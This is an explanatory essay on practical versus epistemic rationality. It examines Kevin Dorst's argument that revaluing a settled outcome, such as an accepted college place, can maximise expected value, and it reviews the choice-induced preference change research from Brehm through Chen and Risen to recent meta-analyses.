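# Practical and epistemic rationality: when it is rational to value more highly what you already have

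## What are practical and epistemic rationality?

Practical rationality, also called instrumental rationality, is choosing and acting to get what one wants or has reason to want. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in ways that respond to evidence and aim at truth. A woman who wants to catch the 8.15 train, knows the timetable and still leaves the house at 8.30 has failed practically. If she leaves at 8.30 because she has talked herself into thinking the train always runs late, despite years of experience to the contrary, her failure is epistemic, since her timing is sensible given what she believes. The essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* describes instrumental rationality as systematically achieving your values, and likens a false belief to a map that does not match the territory.

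Practical and epistemic rationality usually support each other. For example, accurate beliefs about train times help people catch their trains. But the two can conflict. *Confusion over two kinds of rationality* (Rationally Speaking, 2012) gives the example of a person who is happier because they irrationally believe the world is in a better state than it is. If that person wants to be happy, the belief helps them achieve their goal even though it is epistemically irrational.

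Lee (2024), in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, discusses a starker case from the philosopher Roderick Firth. John Doe has an illness that usually kills. His chance of recovery is 10 per cent, and firmly believing that he will recover would raise it to 30 per cent. If he wants to live, he has an excellent practical reason to get himself to believe it. But even then he would be more likely to die than recover, so the belief would probably be false. Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief, reply that there is no real conflict, because John has a reason to *bring about* the belief but no reason to *hold* it. Lee accepts the distinction but denies that it solves John's problem, because John still cannot both do what might save him and believe only what his evidence supports.

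It can be hard to tell whether a failure of rationality is practical or epistemic. In *Practical irrationality or epistemic irrationality?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers people who pay a good deal extra to avoid an airline with a very slightly higher crash rate. We can't tell from the purchase alone why they do this. They may be buying peace of mind, in which case there may be nothing wrong with them. Or they may overestimate the danger, in which case the fault lies in what they believe, although it shows up in what they buy.

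### Expected value

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, gives practical rationality an exact form for cases where an agent does not know what will happen. It starts from a utility function, which is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents the agent's preferences. The expected value of an act is then the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists mostly write "expected utility" and put it like this, where *A* is the act, *o* an outcome, *P* a probability and *U* the utility function:

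$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected value calculation with an umbrella. Someone about to go on a long walk thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. They value staying dry without carrying an umbrella at 10, staying dry while carrying one at 5, and getting wet at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, while taking it gives 5 whatever the weather. A walker who maximises expected value therefore takes the umbrella.

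Now suppose that the walker's utilities are different, and the forecast is the same.

| | Dry, hands free | Dry, with umbrella | Wet | Expected value of taking it | Expected value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of utilities | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Second set of utilities | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |

Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes in the same order. But with the second set, the walker minds a soaking less relative to the nuisance of the umbrella, and so does better to leave it behind. The best act depends on how much the walker values each outcome as well as on the probabilities.

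The arithmetic doesn't determine where those valuations come from, and decision theorists have mostly taken them as given before the choice begins. In *Preference Change*, a short introduction from 2023, Strohmaier and Messerli describe static preferences as the working assumption for most of the field's history. The theory has critics on other grounds too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists problems with infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, but still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

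The arithmetic also doesn't determine what the numbers measure. Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians who followed him took them to measure pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists usually take them to measure preference, so that a higher number means only that the agent prefers that outcome. The philosopher John Broome takes them to measure how good outcomes actually are.

These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same person. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives the hypothetical example of a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. His "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in his choices, is the same for both, but his "experienced utility", how the outcome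 feels when it happens, is very different. The paper also uses the term "predicted utility" for a person's beliefs about how an outcome will feel. The amnesiac's prediction is wrong every morning because he never expects the shock.

### The college that said yes

When Kevin Dorst, now a philosopher at MIT, applied to college, he wanted to go to Pomona, in California, for the sunshine, the small classes and the freedom he associated with the West Coast. Pomona and Claremont McKenna rejected him, Northwestern put him on its waiting list, and Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) offered him a place. Within a few weeks he had convinced himself that this was the best result he could have had. His brother was at WashU, home was only two hours away, and it would be much easier to buy the motorcycle he wanted. He was even relieved that Pomona had rejected him, since otherwise he might have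 gone there. Dorst thinks that changes of heart like this are often perfectly rational, because they often maximise expected value.

It is less clear what changed when he had his change of heart. His desires may have changed, so that he came to *want* WashU more. With both offers in hand, he would have picked Pomona in March but WashU by May.

He may instead have come to *expect to enjoy* WashU more. Suppose that in March he would have predicted his enjoyment of four years there at 6 out of 10, and in May he predicted 8. This change in his forecast, or predicted utility, could happen without any change in what he wanted, because a person can expect to have a lovely time in one place and still long to be in another.

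Or he may have come to *judge* WashU a better college for him than he had thought, regardless of what he wanted or how much he expected to enjoy it. Many people think a career in medicine would be good but don't want one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, some philosophers regard desires and judgements of goodness as very different, even though either can lead a person to act.

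A person's desires, forecasts and judgements of worth usually rise and fall together, and Dorst's story does not separate them. The brother, the short drive home and the motorcycle could have influenced any of the three. His relief about Pomona complicates this further, because it concerns a life he never led. He could think better of WashU without thinking less of Pomona, but it would be hard, if not impossible, to be glad he escaped Pomona while still thinking as well of it as before.

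### What each kind of rationality has to say

A forecast is a belief about the future, so it can turn out to be false. If the evidence in March supported a 6, and only some letters have arrived since, then a forecast of 8 starts to look like John Doe's confidence in his recovery. But a student who arrives determined to like the place may have a better time there as a result, which would make the 8 true. Whether and when a changed valuation can be false needs a separate argument.

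Desires are harder to fault in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a view, going back to David Hume, that basic desires cannot be criticised as mistaken. Its defenders appeal to "direction of fit". A belief is meant to fit the world, so a mismatch counts against the belief, but the world is meant to fit a desire, so a mismatch does not count against the desire. On this view, neither the eighteen-year-old who still longs for Pomona in May nor the one who has stopped has made an error. Other philosophers hold that some or all preferences are a kind of belief, in which case the same questions about evidence apply to them.

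Whether a judgement of worth is a matter of epistemic or practical rationality depends on what worth is. If there are facts about which college was better for Dorst, independent of what he wanted, his judgement can be right or wrong, and a rejection letter is poor evidence of which college was better. If a college is good for a person only to the extent that it gives him what he wants, a change in what Dorst wanted could make his new judgement correct.

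Whether the change was practically rational is no easier to settle. If only Dorst's forecast rose, he would have had a more cheerful summer, but his four years at WashU might have been exactly as good or bad as they would have been anyway. If his desire for WashU rose, he was about to get something he wanted more than before. But practical rationality is about getting what one wants, and he would have done better only because his desires had changed, not because he got more of what he originally wanted. Some people think this is obviously a gain, while others think it is cheating.

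Desires often change because beliefs do. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities, and then stops believing that it does, will probably stop preferring it, even though nothing deeper in what that person cares about has changed. Growing tired of a favourite brand of mustard seems different, because it need not involve learning anything new. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a great many apparent changes of taste, including addiction and fashion, result from changes in information, prices and income, while the underlying preferences stay the same. Strohmaier and Messerli think this doesn't explain every case, and that what people want sometimes just changes.

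Dorst presumably already knew that his brother would be at WashU. If he had learned this only in April, and liked WashU more as a result, there would be little to explain. The harder and more interesting case is an agent who comes to value an outcome more without learning anything new about it.

### A settled outcome and an unsettled valuation

A fixed outcome is one that no later choice of the agent will alter. Dorst's rejection from Pomona was fixed the day the letter came. His four years at WashU were not quite fixed, since he could have gone to a backup college or transferred later, but once he knew for certain that he was going there, he could treat them as fixed. Revaluing an outcome means changing how much one values it while the outcome itself stays the same.

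Hardly anyone can revalue something simply by deciding to, but people can take steps that may bring the change about. A student bound for St. Louis can visit the city, look up the courses, make plans with his brother and spend less of the summer looking at pictures of California. Such steps give him only partial control, and they may fail. Dorst's own change of mind seems mostly to have happened to him. The question here is whether it is rational for an agent who sees that such a change is possible to set out to produce it, and whether the agent can do so without self-deception.

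This differs from choosing between options that are still open, where valuations affect the choice. The walker with the second set of utilities leaves the umbrella at home, so someone who had talked herself into those utilities to feel cheerful about the weather would have a 60 per cent chance of getting wet as a result. A student who fell for WashU before applying anywhere might never have applied to Pomona. Once Pomona has rejected him and his place at WashU is certain, he no longer has a choice between the two colleges that his valuation could affect.

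The word "rationalisation" can also cause confusion. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses it for a wide class of cases in which people act first, then make up reasons that would have justified the act, and adjust their beliefs and desires to match. In everyday speech it often means something worse. Suppose Alice sells the piano that she and Bob own together, without asking him, and afterwards says she thought he wanted it gone. She has deprived Bob of the piano and given him a false account of why she sold it. The kind of rationalisation at issue here is coming to see one's own choice or situation as better than one did before. A student who comes round to WashU in this way need not mislead anybody about his motives, so showing that he is rational would not justify what Alice did.

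## Why might it pay to value more what you already have?

Dorst's case for coming round to WashU is an expected-value argument. He makes it informally, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. How good an outcome is for you depends partly on how much you value it when you have it.
2. How much you will value it is partly under your control.
3. The outcome is settled, so you will get it whatever you do now.
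4. The value you would gain by coming to appreciate it more exceeds the effort of doing so.
5. So trying to appreciate it more has a higher expected value than leaving your attitude alone.

Dorst thinks these conditions hold very often, and that when they do, it would be irrational *not* to revalue, because the person would be passing up happiness they could easily have had.

Let *v* be the value of WashU to a student who feels as he does in April, *g* the amount that value would rise if he came to like it more, *p* the probability that trying would work, and *c* the effort of trying. The expected value is *v* + *pg* − *c* if he tries and *v* if he doesn't, so he should try whenever *pg* is greater than *c*. If he thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of raising the value of his four years from 6 to 8, with an effort of 0.5, the expected value is 6.5 if he tries and 6 if he doesn't.

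### What the premises assume

An outcome may be better for you if you value it more because you then enjoy it more. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, describe two men watching the same Super Bowl on television. When the Broncos score, one man exults and the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. Similarly, a woman may be miserable about one pregnancy and delighted about another two years later, because the second time she wants a baby.

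But wanting something more doesn't always make it more enjoyable. Kusser and Spohn point out that people can pursue an aim so grimly that they can't enjoy achieving it, and that people enjoy some things only if they weren't trying to get them. A student determined to love every minute of WashU might have a worse time than one who doesn't much care. Dorst's argument applies only where more appreciation would make the outcome better. Some philosophers would accept his starting point for a different reason, which is that getting what you want is good for you however it feels.

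The premise about control requires only partial control, which the student can get through steps such as visiting St. Louis. How often such steps work is a question for psychologists. Huber, Lynch and colleagues (1997), in *Thinking About Values in Prospect and Retrospect*, discuss James March's remark that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about what will happen and one about how much you will like it. They mostly treat future tastes as something to forecast. Dorst's student can forecast his tastes too, but he can also influence them.

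Because the outcome is settled, *v* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The student only needs to know whether he can make WashU better by enough to outweigh the downsides of doing so, not how good WashU is to begin with. If the outcome were still open, his attitude might affect which outcome he got, and *v* would no longer cancel.

The gain is easy to overestimate, because people get used to things. Huber and colleagues describe a cappuccino machine that gives its owner great pleasure at first and then becomes just another appliance, while cleaning it becomes less of a nuisance. They think buyers have trouble anticipating these changes. A student who works himself up to being thrilled about WashU in May may gain less than he expected, because the thrill may fade by October, and he might have got over his disappointment by then without any effort.

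Even if all four premises hold, they show only that trying to revalue is better than doing nothing. The student could spend the same summer earning money or learning to cook, and one of these might improve his four years more. So it doesn't quite follow that he would be irrational not to revalue. For that, revaluing would have to be the best use of his effort, or take so little effort that it didn't get in the way of anything else.

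The premises also set no limit on how much a person should revalue. *The Desire Machine* describes a minor brain operation that makes people want everything that happens. Dorst's argument seems to support an equally minor operation that would make people want everything they couldn't change. It doesn't support wanting everything that happens, since some of that isn't settled in advance and people could have prevented it.

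### The musical

Dorst illustrates his argument with a time when a friend invited him to a musical. He wasn't particularly excited about it. He knew he tends to enjoy musicals more if he has listened to the soundtrack beforehand, because he can follow the show and get into it, but he didn't expect to enjoy the listening itself. So he had to decide whether to go and whether to listen first.

Let *n* be the value of staying home, *m* the value of going, *l* the value lost by listening, and *e* the enjoyment that listening adds to the performance. Suppose *n* = 5, *m* = 4, *l* = 1 and *e* = 3.

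| | Don't listen first | Listen first |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | *n* = 5 | *n* − *l* = 4 |
| Go to the musical | *m* = 4 | *m* − *l* + *e* = 6 |

He loses 1 by listening to the soundtrack whether or not he goes, and gains 3 from it only if he goes. So listening is worthwhile only if he goes, and then only because *e* is greater than *l*. The sensible plans are to stay home and skip the soundtrack, or to listen to it and then go.

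Which of these is better also depends on *n* and *m*. Going and listening is better when *m* + *e* − *l* is greater than *n*, as it is here, by 6 to 5. But someone could easily miss this if he first asks whether he would enjoy the show as he is now. He then compares 4 with 5, stays home, and never considers the soundtrack. Changing either choice alone would make things worse, since going without listening gives 4, and so does listening without going. He has to consider changing both together to see that he could get 6.

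Listening can make sense even if he might not go. If the probability that he will go is *q*, listening adds *qe* − *l* to the expected value of his evening. With these numbers, listening is worthwhile if the chance that he will go is greater than one in three. A student who is very likely, but not quite certain, to have a place at WashU could reason in the same way.

Now suppose the musical is worse, so that *m* is only 2. Going and listening to the soundtrack is then worth 4, and he would do better to stay home. But if he has already promised his friend and is definitely going, he should still listen, because that raises the value of his evening from 2 to 4.

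Dorst's argument likewise supports making WashU better for himself, which would be worth doing even if Pomona would have been better still. It gives him no direct reason to be glad that Pomona rejected him. Thinking less of Pomona would help only if pining for California would have spoiled his time in St. Louis, which it might have.

Foresight can also matter in choosing a college. Suppose both colleges had accepted Dorst. If he expected to grow fonder of whichever he attended by the same amount, the effect would not change his choice. But if he expected to grow much fonder of WashU than of Pomona, he might expect to be happier at WashU despite wanting Pomona more now. Huber and colleagues think a rational chooser should try to account for predictable changes like this, and should give less weight to distant outcomes when the changes are hard to predict.

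### If you enjoy it because you want it

How much the student should want WashU in the first place is a puzzle. Normally, we can work out how much to want something by asking what it will lead to and how good that will be. Kusser and Spohn argue that this method fails when the result depends directly on how much we want the thing.

Valuing what you already have more highly usually brings no benefit, because wanting something usually makes a difference only through what you do. Wanting to catch a train, for example, affects whether you catch it only through actions such as leaving the house on time. But wanting to be at WashU can affect how happy you are there even after you have arrived, through what goes on in your head. So to know how much to want to be at WashU, you need to know how happy it would make you, which depends on how much you want to be there.

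For example, suppose that the student cares only about being happy at college, and values happiness at 10 and unhappiness at 0. If the strength of his desire for WashU is below 5, he has a 30 per cent chance of being happy there. If it is 5 or more, he has an 80 per cent chance. A student whose desire is 3 calculates WashU's expected value as 0.3 × 10 = 3, and one whose desire is 8 calculates it as 0.8 × 10 = 8. Each concludes that he wants WashU exactly as much as he should.

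Kusser and Spohn suggest starting from a degree of wanting that the calculation will confirm, but they accept that there may be more than one such degree. They consider the problem serious for decision theory. They think a person choosing a profession can't simply ask which would be most satisfying, because the answer depends partly on how much the person wants to belong to each. Broome (1994), in *The mutual determination of wants and benefits*, agrees that wanting affects benefit and benefit should affect wanting, but argues that decision theory can easily handle this.

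Dorst's student faces a simpler problem. He is going to WashU anyway, and can compare arriving there wanting it at 3 with arriving there wanting it at 8. Each has a definite expected value. If he can raise his attitude from 3 to 8, and doing so subtracts 1 from the value, he ends up with 7 instead of 3. He correctly calculated that 3 was the right amount to want it, but he took his attitude as given.

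### Does the standard stay the same?

The musical is a good example of why preparing to enjoy something can be rational. But listening to a soundtrack may not be much like changing how much you value a college. Dorst wanted an enjoyable evening before he listened and still wanted one afterwards. The soundtrack helped him get more of what he wanted.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, give an economic model of almost exactly this case. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker think that we can explain this without any change in taste. In their model, a person's utility depends on music appreciation, *M*, and on everything else, *Z*:

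$$U = U(M, Z), \qquad M = M(t, S)$$

Here *t* is the time the person spends on music and *S* is their "consumption capital", the skill and experience that help them appreciate it. Listening builds up *S*, and a higher *S* makes each further hour produce more appreciation. So people who have heard a lot of music may well choose to hear more of it, even though *U* hasn't changed. On this account, Dorst's hour with the soundtrack raised his *S*, so he appreciated the music more in the theatre.

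Some changes of heart about a college work like this too. A student who learns his way around St. Louis and makes friends there will probably enjoy college more, and he wanted to enjoy it all along. But suppose a student cares only about freedom and being close to his family, and between April and May he comes to care less about freedom and more about being close to his family. The table scores each college out of 10 on both, then gives its overall value by his April and May weights.

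| | Freedom | Closeness to family | Value by earlier weights (0.8 and 0.2) | Value by later weights (0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WashU | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| Pomona | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

He now prefers WashU to Pomona, though neither college has changed and he won't have any more freedom or see any more of his family than he expected to in April. By his earlier weights, WashU is still worth 4.2, and by his later weights it was already worth 7.2 in April. His apparent gain of 3 points comes from subtracting its value on the earlier weights from its value on the later ones. This doesn't settle which weights should count.

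There is also a technical reason to be suspicious of the 3 points. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, imagines a person who cares about comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, and whose preferences between them depend on age, *t*. We could represent those preferences by either of these functions:

$$U = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

$$V = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{t}-1\right)\log e$$

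At any given age, *U* and *V* rank all combinations of comfort and excitement in the same order, so they represent the same preferences. But if a person with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement ages from 20 to 60, *U* rises from 3.77 to 3.93, while *V* falls from 18.85 to 6.55 (using natural logarithms). These changes don't show whether the person prefers being older. If the rise in *U* showed that they did, the fall in *V* would show the opposite. Age is a cause of the preferences here, and the functions don't represent any preferences about age itself.

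The student's weights raise the same question as age. If his numbers represent only what he prefers, a higher number for WashU after his preferences change doesn't show that he is better off, or that he wanted the change. If they measure how much he enjoys college, this problem doesn't arise, because a person can be happier in one year than another regardless of what he prefers. Dorst mostly writes about happiness, and his argument is strongest when read that way. A student who wanted to be happy in April, and makes himself happier at WashU, has done well by a standard he held throughout.

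### A toaster with a good attitude

In a footnote, Dorst replies to the worry that people whose values change are open to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off for certain. He suggests that we may not need to talk about changing values at all if we describe outcomes more finely. Getting a toaster and having a good attitude toward it would then be a different outcome from getting it and having a bad attitude. Someone who comes to like her toaster has just become more likely to get an outcome she valued highly from the start, without changing how much she values any outcome.

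This works well for the toaster. Both before and after she cheers up about it, she would presumably rather own a toaster and be pleased with it than own one and wish it were a coffee-maker. Her ranking of the finely described outcomes stays the same, just as Dorst's ranking of the four possible evenings did when he listened to the soundtrack.

On this description, however, her outcome is not settled. She is certainly getting a toaster, but she can still affect whether she gets it with a good attitude or a bad one. Cheering up becomes an ordinary choice between open outcomes, like buying good bread to go with the toaster. It is then easy to see why cheering up could be rational, but it isn't revaluing in the sense of valuing the same outcome more.

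What counts as a good attitude also matters. Dorst mentions resolving to eat more toast, which someone could do without changing any deeper preference. But if having a good attitude means preferring toasters to coffee-makers, a preference has changed, and the new description just counts that change as part of the outcome. This is harmless if she always favoured having the new preference, but otherwise it doesn't help.

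In April, a student might prefer being restless at WashU to being content there, because he thinks that being content with his second choice would be a kind of giving up. By May he is content, and glad of it. He has changed his mind about which outcome is better, even though both outcomes already include his attitude. We could describe the outcomes even more finely, so that they include whether he is glad to be content, but he might have changed his mind about that too.

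The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed a much more general version of the same move. If two people seem to have different preferences, something must cause the difference, and Kolm thought that once we include that cause in the outcomes they are choosing between, their preferences must be identical. Broome argues this is a mistake. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge. He knows he would care less about knowledge as a financial adviser, but he cares about it now. He would expect a financial adviser to prefer her own life, even though the description of each life already includes the values that go with it.

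Broome compares two people, but the same thing could happen to one person over time. Suppose an academic takes a job in finance, knowing that in ten years she will love the money and have stopped caring about research. Before she starts, she thinks this life would be worse than an academic one, however satisfied she would be with it. Ten years later, she thinks it is better. She took her new attitude into account when she first compared the two lives, but her preference between them has still changed.

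So Dorst's redescription removes a change of value when people would already have welcomed the new attitude, as most of us would with a toaster. But the change remains when they would have objected to it, which is more likely with a career or a religion.

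## Can people change what they value, and do they after a choice?

Dorst's argument assumes that how much you will value an outcome is partly up to you. The student bound for WashU can see that he would be happier if he liked the place more, but seeing this doesn't make him like it. Some philosophers doubt that people can adopt an attitude just because it would be good to have it. Psychologists have mostly asked instead whether people's preferences shift after a choice, and they have been arguing about the answer since the 1950s.

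### A million dollars for an intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will reach your account in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you can keep it whether or not you drink.

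The million is harder to win than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You can work this out tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do something you are sure you won't do. Kavka doesn't allow tricks such as hypnosis, or paying someone to punish you if you back out. He concludes that people can't form an intention merely because having it would benefit them, since they also need a reason to do the thing they intend. David Gauthier disagreed, arguing that a rational person could form such an intention and carry it out, because people who can do that end up better off.

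The student's position is easier than this. Liking WashU doesn't commit him to doing something he will later have no reason to do. There is also nothing good about drinking the toxin, whereas at WashU he has his brother, the short drive home and the motorcycle.

### Reasons to like something and reasons to want to like it

His brother's presence is a reason to like WashU that concerns WashU itself. He also has a reason to like it because he would be happier if he did, but this reason concerns the benefit of having the attitude. Derek Parfit called the first kind of reason "object-given" and the second "state-given". Lee gives the example of an evil demon who will exterminate the human race unless we admire him. The threat would give us an excellent reason to want to admire the demon, but it doesn't make him admirable, so many philosophers call it the "wrong kind of reason" for admiring him.

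The philosopher Jonathan Way defends this view for beliefs with an argument that Lee also discusses. Way argues that a reason for a belief should be able to serve as a premise in good reasoning towards it, but "believing in God would benefit me, therefore God exists" is bad reasoning. He therefore agrees with the evidentialists that such a benefit is only a reason to bring the belief about.

It is less clear that the same goes for preferences. Christian Piller argues in *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006) that the benefits of having a preference can be reasons for it, even if the benefits of having a belief never are. A lot depends on whether preferences have a standard of correctness, as beliefs have truth. If preferring WashU is correct only when WashU is better, the benefits of preferring it seem as irrelevant as the demon's threat. Without such a standard,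 it is harder to say why those benefits are the wrong kind of reason.

This dispute mostly doesn't affect Dorst's argument, which needs only a reason to *bring about* a better attitude. Way accepts that there are such reasons. Also, admiring the demon doesn't make him more admirable, but if liking WashU makes the student's time there more enjoyable, the student gains an ordinary reason to like it. The dispute does affect how he should go about coming to like WashU. If people can respond only to reasons about the object, he has to dwell on WashU itself rather than on how nice it would be to like it.

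Jon Elster, who also wrote about the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour, made the related argument that some mental states are "essentially by-products", meaning that they arise only as side effects of actions aimed at something else. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep keeps herself awake, and someone who tries to be spontaneous won't look spontaneous. Elster thought people could still influence such states indirectly. The insomniac can take a pill, or read something dull until she forgets that she is trying to sleep.

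Elster thought that a person who sets out to acquire a belief may also need to forget having done so. John Doe, the patient whose confidence would improve his chances, might lose that confidence if he remembered adopting it for that purpose. Remembering seems less likely to undermine a liking. A woman who started going to the opera every month to become an opera lover can remember why she started and still love opera. So the student probably doesn't need to hide his plan from himself, although it might help to stop checking every evening whether it has worked.

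### Indirect routes

There are several indirect ways of coming to like something. One is practice, as when Dorst listened to the soundtrack before the musical.

People also tend to come to like things merely because they have encountered them before. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes this "mere exposure effect" as robust across many domains. This is one reason visiting St. Louis might help the student.

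Attention can also shift preferences a little. In cue-approach training, people look at pictures of items and press a button, for no reward, whenever a cue accompanies one. Later they choose between "Go" items, which had the cue, and "NoGo" items, which didn't. *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change* (2025) describes an experiment with two groups. Just after training, the odds of choosing a Go item were 1.25 to 1 (about 56 per cent of choices) in the group with a neutral cue, and 1.20 to 1 in the group whose cue was linked to an incentive. The neutral-cue group had almost the same preference one month and three months later, but the incentive-cue group had lost it after a month. This is decent evidence that a preference can change without new information about the item, and that the change can last for a while. However, the researchers chose the Go items, and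 the participants weren't trying to like them more.

Reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently to feel differently about it, is closest to what Dorst describes. He thought about his brother and the motorcycle rather than training himself with cues. A student can do this on purpose and with true thoughts.

### Brehm's appliances

Dorst's evidence that people often revalue what they get begins with a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm. Brehm asked women to rate household items, including a toaster and a coffee-maker, on a scale from 1 to 8. He then let each woman choose one of two items to keep. He told her he had picked the pair at random, but one was an item she had rated highly, and the other was one she had rated either nearly as high or clearly lower. Afterwards she rated all the items again.

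After choosing, the women on average rated the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the "spreading of alternatives". If a woman's rating of the toaster she chose rises from 5 to 6 and her rating of the lamp she rejected falls from 5 to 4.5, the spread is 1.5.

The usual explanation comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions don't fit together. A woman who has just picked the toaster over the lamp can ease this discomfort about the toaster's bad points and the lamp's good ones by coming to like the toaster a little more and the lamp a little less. Other psychologists think people work out what they like partly by observing what they choose.

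Researchers repeated Brehm's experiment many times, with record albums, holidays, jobs and snacks, and kept finding the spread. Dorst thinks we should trust such results despite their age, because the pattern is familiar from everyday life. But the experiment has a flaw that nobody took seriously for about fifty years.

### How ratings can spread when nobody's preferences move

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen identified the flaw. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives a toaster a 5 today might give it a 6 tomorrow without liking it more. Chen and Risen argue that this imprecision, combined with the way researchers calculate the spread, can make people's preferences seem to have changed when they haven't.

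Suppose 100 people each rate a toaster and a lamp at 5, and these first ratings all happen to be off by one. Fifty of the people actually like the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other fifty like the lamp at 6 and the toaster at 4. How much they like each item never changes during the experiment.

Now suppose each person chooses the item they really like more, then rates both again. The second ratings are as likely to be too high as too low, so the errors cancel out on average.

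| | Real liking throughout | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item the person chose | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Item the person rejected | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The gap between the ratings has grown from 0 to 2, even though choosing did not change how much people liked either item. The researcher only learned from each person's choice which item that person had underrated at the start.

People don't have to choose perfectly for this to happen. Let *g* be the real gap in liking between the two items and *q* the probability that a person picks the one they really prefer. If the first ratings are equal, the expected spread is

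$$qg - (1-q)g = (2q-1)\,g$$

If 80 per cent of people pick the item they prefer, the spread is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The spread is zero only if people choose at random (*q* = 1/2) or like the two items equally.

Chen and Risen offered a general proof that spread will appear whenever ratings and choices both partly reflect preferences and the ratings are imperfect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong, because people can satisfy all these assumptions without producing any spread, although the result does hold in particular cases. The proof can fail when the items' first ratings differ. Part of that difference is probably error, so it tends to shrink at the second rating, which counteracts the spread. But researchers usually offer people items with similar ratings, because those choices are difficult, and Chen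 and Risen's objection still applies to them.

The same mistake can occur without any ratings. In a 2007 experiment, four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. They then chose between B, which they had rejected, and a third sticker, C. The researchers expected them to pick B 50 per cent of the time if their preferences hadn't changed. The children picked it only 37 per cent of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that rejecting B had made them like it less. But suppose a child slightly prefers some stickers to others, and chose A because she prefers it to B. Her possible rankings are ABC, ACB and CAB. B ranks above C in only one of the three, so we should expect children whose preferences never change to pick B about a third of the time.

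Chen and Risen also tested their objection directly by asking 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Before the second ranking, half of the students chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. The other half made this choice after the second ranking, so it couldn't have influenced either ranking. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places for students who chose before the second ranking and by 1.75 places for those who chose after it, a difference that could easily have been chance.

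The students in this experiment made a dozen choices and knew they would get only one of the posters they picked, so they may not have cared much about any one choice. In a second experiment, with 100 students, Chen and Risen promised everyone the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for students who chose before ranking the prints a second time and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. If choosing made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. Choosing may therefore have caused about half of the 1.94-place spread.

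### Experiments that avoid the problem

One way to separate real changes from the artefact (the part of the spread that comes from the method) is to have everyone choose, but some people only after the second rating. Another is to make sure that people's choices can't reflect their preferences. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second. The flashes were really strings of nonsense. People later gave higher ratings than before to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change.

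Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes gave them false feedback by presenting the rejected face as the one they had picked. People later chose these faces more often, and rated them as more attractive when seeing each one by itself. Existing preferences can't easily explain this, because people had originally rejected those faces.

Izuma and Murayama combined four results from experiments that dealt with the artefact and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26. Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An earlier analysis of eighteen studies that hadn't dealt with the artefact found an effect of 0.61.

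Four results are not many, but Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs meant to exclude the artefact. They found an average effect of 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that journals' preference for positive results explained it. In a simple comparison of two groups, an effect of this size would mean that a random person from the group that chose has about a 61 per cent chance of showing more spread than a random person from the control group. Dorst's confidence in the basic finding therefore looks justified, although the effect is smaller than psychologists believed for most of the time they have studied it.

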